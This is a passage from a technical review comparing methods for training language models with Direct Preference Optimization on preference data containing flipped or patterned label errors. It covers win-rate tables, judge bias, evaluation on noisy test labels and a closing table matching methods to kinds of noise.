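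*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* examines how much a larger dataset helps. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards, and much smaller reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a prompt. The true reward of these picks rose with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This curve still fitted well when random choice noise changed 33.6% of the labels. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was about 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 without noise.

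This result is limited evidence about label flips because the noise came from the Bradley-Terry model, which the logistic loss already allows for. The curve could also fit well even if noise lowered every point, because the fit depends only on the curve's shape.

The slow growth suggests that a large dataset can lose some information with little harm. If flipping 20% of labels only made 300,000 labels as informative as 108,000, the predicted improvement would fall by about 4%. Real flips can do more harm because they also distort the rewards.

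### The RW-DPO comparison

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with up to 30% of labels flipped at random. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate, ran PLC-DPO with its published settings, and trained three models for each condition. After two passes over the data, each model answered 2,000 prompts, and a reward model compared the answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means that a method did as well as DPO without added flips.

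| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% |

DPO loses about 4 points at each of the first two steps and 7 at the last, which fits the earlier pattern. rDPO recovers between 3.5 and 5.5 points. cDPO does worse than DPO, as expected if smoothing acts like a second round of flips. RW-DPO's slight rise is almost certainly due to chance, since random flips only remove information and its three runs at 30% had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

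PLC-DPO and RW-DPO resisted flips only after enough training. The next table shows how many points each method was ahead of DPO after one and two passes. RW-DPO discounted labels more readily in the one-pass runs.

| Flips | RW-DPO, one pass | RW-DPO, two passes | PLC-DPO, one pass | PLC-DPO, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 12.6 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
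| 30% | 5.2 | 20.6 | 6.2 | 19.5 |

After one pass, raising the flip rate from 0% to 30% lowered RW-DPO's score by 17 points and PLC-DPO's by 16, compared with 11 for DPO. Both methods use the model's own margins to identify labels that may be wrong, and those margins are unreliable early in training.

### Do the gains come from correcting labels?

PLC-DPO moved about 11% of the total weight onto reversed labels, but it targeted flipped labels no better than chance. When 10%, 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, they received that same percentage of the correction. RW-DPO moved only 3% to 5% of the weight, but flipped labels received 1.7 to 2.6 times the share expected by chance. Although RW-DPO targeted the flips more accurately, the two methods had practically the same win rates.

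Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the final model, which may have memorised some flips. Cho and colleagues, who developed PLC-DPO, report mixed results. In the test described earlier, with 20% of labels corrupted, a corrupted label had a higher flip weight than an untouched one in 73% of random pairings. In another test, where they corrupted what they call hard pairs, the figure was 49%, also with 20% corrupted. With 5% corrupted it was 29%, so the corrupted label usually looked more trustworthy than the untouched one.

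Ordinary regularisation, meaning anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, is another possible explanation for PLC-DPO's gain, but uniform smoothing can't account for it. Spreading PLC-DPO's 11% evenly over all pairs would have been close to using cDPO with ε = 0.11. With 10% flips, cDPO with ε = 0.1 scored 43.9%, 2 points below DPO and 10 below PLC-DPO. PLC-DPO mainly corrects labels that contradict the model's current ranking, which strengthens preferences the model already has.

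cDPO had the lowest win rate but was the most accurate on held-out pairs. Averaged over the three flip rates, models trained with cDPO agreed with 66.2% of the original labels, compared with 65.2% for DPO, 63.0% for RW-DPO and 62.4% for PLC-DPO. If the leading methods had won by recovering the dataset's preferences from noisy labels, they should have been more accurate than DPO.

They may instead have moved the model towards preferences shared by the judge, which was one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Cho and colleagues found that a reward model from this series disagreed with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's held-out labels, and PLC-DPO tended to give those labels high flip weights. Reversing such labels should raise the win rate with this judge even if the labels are correct.

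PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO on Qwen2.5-7B was smaller with a different judge. With a Skywork judge, PLC-DPO won 61.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and only 200 of the AlpacaEval prompts, it won 56.8% and 61.3%. Some of the advantage therefore seems to hold across judges, but the margins of error on the Claude results are about 7 and 11 points.

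Cho and colleagues also tested PLC-DPO with parts removed, on data with no added label flips. The full method won 59.0% of comparisons with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks. Without the option to reverse labels, it won 51.6%. A version that only gave uncertain labels less weight won 53.4%, and one that only rescaled the margins won 51.2%. The researchers chose these benchmarks because the pattern was clearest there, so the averages probably overstate the method's advantage. Even so, most of the gain came from reversing labels, though none had been deliberately flipped.

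PLC-DPO won 74.3% of comparisons with DPO on HH-Golden, the cleaned-up version of Anthropic's data. Few of HH-Golden's labels should be wrong, so label errors can't explain this result, though they could explain the results on UltraFeedback, which may contain many.

PLC-DPO's advantage on HH-RLHF looks more like regularisation than label correction. Many of the dataset's responses are worse than what the model could already write, and every method eventually made the model worse. This decline came latest with PLC-DPO. About 45% of the way through training, it had a win rate of 87.8% on HH-RLHF prompts, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods. A method that learned more slowly from poor responses would show the same advantage, even if it corrected no labels.

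The results on the original labels give a rough estimate of how much of the gain is unrelated to added flips. After two passes, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO led DPO by 3 to 4 points on the original labels and by about 20 points with 30% flips. If the benefit unrelated to flips is the same at every flip rate, it accounts for less than a fifth of the lead at 30% and between a third and a half at 10%. After one pass, it could account for nearly all of the lead.

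A better test would tune DPO just as carefully, trying several values of β, learning rates and training lengths. Simply training for a second pass on the original labels raised DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50.0%.

### PLC-DPO's own noise test

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one pass at each flip rate and compared its answers to the Vicuna prompts with those from DPO trained on the original labels:

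| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 53.1% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 61.3% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 58.8% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

PLC-DPO leads throughout, but the individual figures are unreliable. Each comes from one training run and 80 prompts, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The apparent gains for PLC-DPO and ROPO from extra flips are very unlikely to be real. Results also vary with the random seed. When Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO using three seeds and compared each model with the one from the first seed, the average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

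Without added flips, PLC-DPO's lead on this small model was larger on Vicuna than on any of the other six benchmarks that Cho and colleagues used. On the 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate was only 52.5%.

PLC-DPO resisted flips here after a single pass, but it did not resist them in Luo and colleagues' comparison. Dataset size may explain the difference. One pass over the full UltraFeedback data takes about 1,000 updates, whereas Luo and colleagues' two passes over a smaller sample took 621.

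Cho and colleagues repeated the noise test on Qwen2.5-7B with two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. This time they measured win rates against a DPO model trained on the same labels, including any flips, so a rising win rate partly reflects the DPO model getting worse.

| Dataset and flip rate | PLC-DPO | ROPO | RE-PO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, 0% | 50.0% | 25.9% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
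| Nectar, 20% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| Nectar, 30% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| ORPO-mix, 0% | 50.9% | 50.3% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| ORPO-mix, 20% | 60.5% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 69.5% | 68.7% | 49.8% | 51.9% |

ROPO is about as good as PLC-DPO when many labels are flipped, but on the original Nectar labels it loses three-quarters of its comparisons with DPO. A developer who overestimates the noise could therefore end up with a much worse model by choosing ROPO over DPO. On the original labels of both datasets, PLC-DPO is no worse than DPO and at most slightly better.

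Methods often do best in the papers that introduce them. RE-PO improved all eight combinations of model and loss in its own paper, but averaged 49.2% against DPO across 57 comparisons that Cho and colleagues ran without added flips. Dr. DPO averaged 50.3%, ROPO 46.7% and PLC-DPO 60.5%. Luo and colleagues' results are valuable support for PLC-DPO because they come from researchers with a competing method. Cho and colleagues also list rDPO at 55.5%, but they cite a paper about response length for it, so it may not be the flip correction of the same name.

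### When errors follow a pattern

Random flips are convenient for experiments, but real mistakes may depend on what annotators are looking at. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied such mistakes in simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, where an agent learns from comparisons between trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour). They made the errors depend on features of the trajectories, on how similar the two trajectories were, or on the difference in reward. They also used a language model's errors.

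In some of these settings, a leading noise-robust method learned much less well. A method with no explicit noise handling outperformed it in most settings. The language model's errors resembled the feature-dependent noise, which is a concern for datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model.

A likely reason is that a model can learn the pattern in the errors, which makes correct labels look suspect. Errors between similar trajectories could cause a different problem, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for mistakes on close pairs. A method that discards those labels therefore loses information and gains little. These explanations are untested, and control tasks differ from language modelling in many ways. But the results show that a method that works against random flips may not work against other errors.

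FA-DPO did well against label flips that followed a pattern, but only in tests where its features could represent that pattern. Developers seldom know in advance which features matter.

### Testing models on noisy labels

Held-out labels contain errors too, and this distorts measured accuracy. If labels flip at random with probability ε, a model that ranks a share a of the test pairs correctly has

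measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

At ε = 0.2, a perfect model scores 80% on the noisy test labels. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 77% and 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3. Their order stays the same, but confirming it takes about 2.8 times as many test pairs as with clean labels.

Taking the majority of three votes on each pair would lower the error rate from 20% to about 10% and widen the gap to 4 points. But if the number of votes is fixed, collecting one vote on each of three times as many pairs is a more reliable way to identify the better model. Repeated votes are more useful for estimating the true accuracy of one model.

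Patterned errors in the test labels can explain why RW-DPO and PLC-DPO had lower held-out accuracy than DPO, but random errors can't, because they don't change the order of the methods. Suppose 20% of test labels are wrong because annotators picked the longer response. A model that shares this bias and is otherwise perfect has a true accuracy of 80% but scores 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% and unrelated errors scores only 74%.

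Win rates have the same weakness. If a judge errs at random in 20% of comparisons, a true win rate of 65% looks like 59%. But if the trained model has learned the judge's biases, the measured win rate can be too high. The win rates from Luo and colleagues and from Cho and colleagues all come from automated judges, so they don't directly show that people would prefer the responses.

### Matching a method to the noise

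The choice of method depends mainly on whether errors are random, whether they can be traced to known features or people, and whether they are errors at all. Planted pairs and repeated labels can help answer these questions. The table combines the results above with those from earlier sections. The drawbacks it lists apply when the labels turn out to be clean.

| What is known about the noise | Method | Support | Cost on clean data |
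|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare or mostly on close pairs | Ordinary logistic loss with short training | The scaling trend held when Bradley-Terry noise changed a third of the labels | None |
| Random flips at a known rate | Flip likelihood or rDPO | In Luo and colleagues' tests, both cut estimation error by over a third in simulations, and rDPO added 4.6 points of win rate | Two to three times DPO's estimation error if the assumed rate is above zero |
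| Random flips at an unknown rate | PLC-DPO or RW-DPO, with enough training | Average win rate of 54%, compared with 41% for DPO | No loss of win rate, but 2 to 3 points less accuracy on held-out labels |
| Random flips, and only the order of responses matters | Sigmoid loss | 2.5 to 5.2 points above DPO with 40% flips | No average loss in tests, but the reward differences lose their meaning |
| A few gross errors on easy pairs | Student-t link with seven degrees of freedom | Theory only for this setting, with no language-model tests | Almost none on ordinary pairs |
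| Flips depend on known features | FA-DPO | 71% accuracy, compared with 52% for DPO, with 40% of labels flipped by a learnable rule | None seen |
| Flips depend on unknown features | Ordinary loss and better labels | Plain training beat a robust method in most of Li and colleagues' settings | The price of new labels |
| Some annotators are careless, and their identities are known | Reliability model such as Crowd-BT or RGPO | Median gain of about 2.4 points for RGPO | Little tested; RGPO discards likely ties |
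| Some annotators are hostile | A limit on labels per person, possibly with trimming | Trimming brought the policy 9% closer to clean DPO in a targeted attack | Loss of good data, which can outweigh the benefit |
| People sincerely disagree | None of these corrections | Robust methods can treat minority votes as mistakes | Loss of minority preferences |
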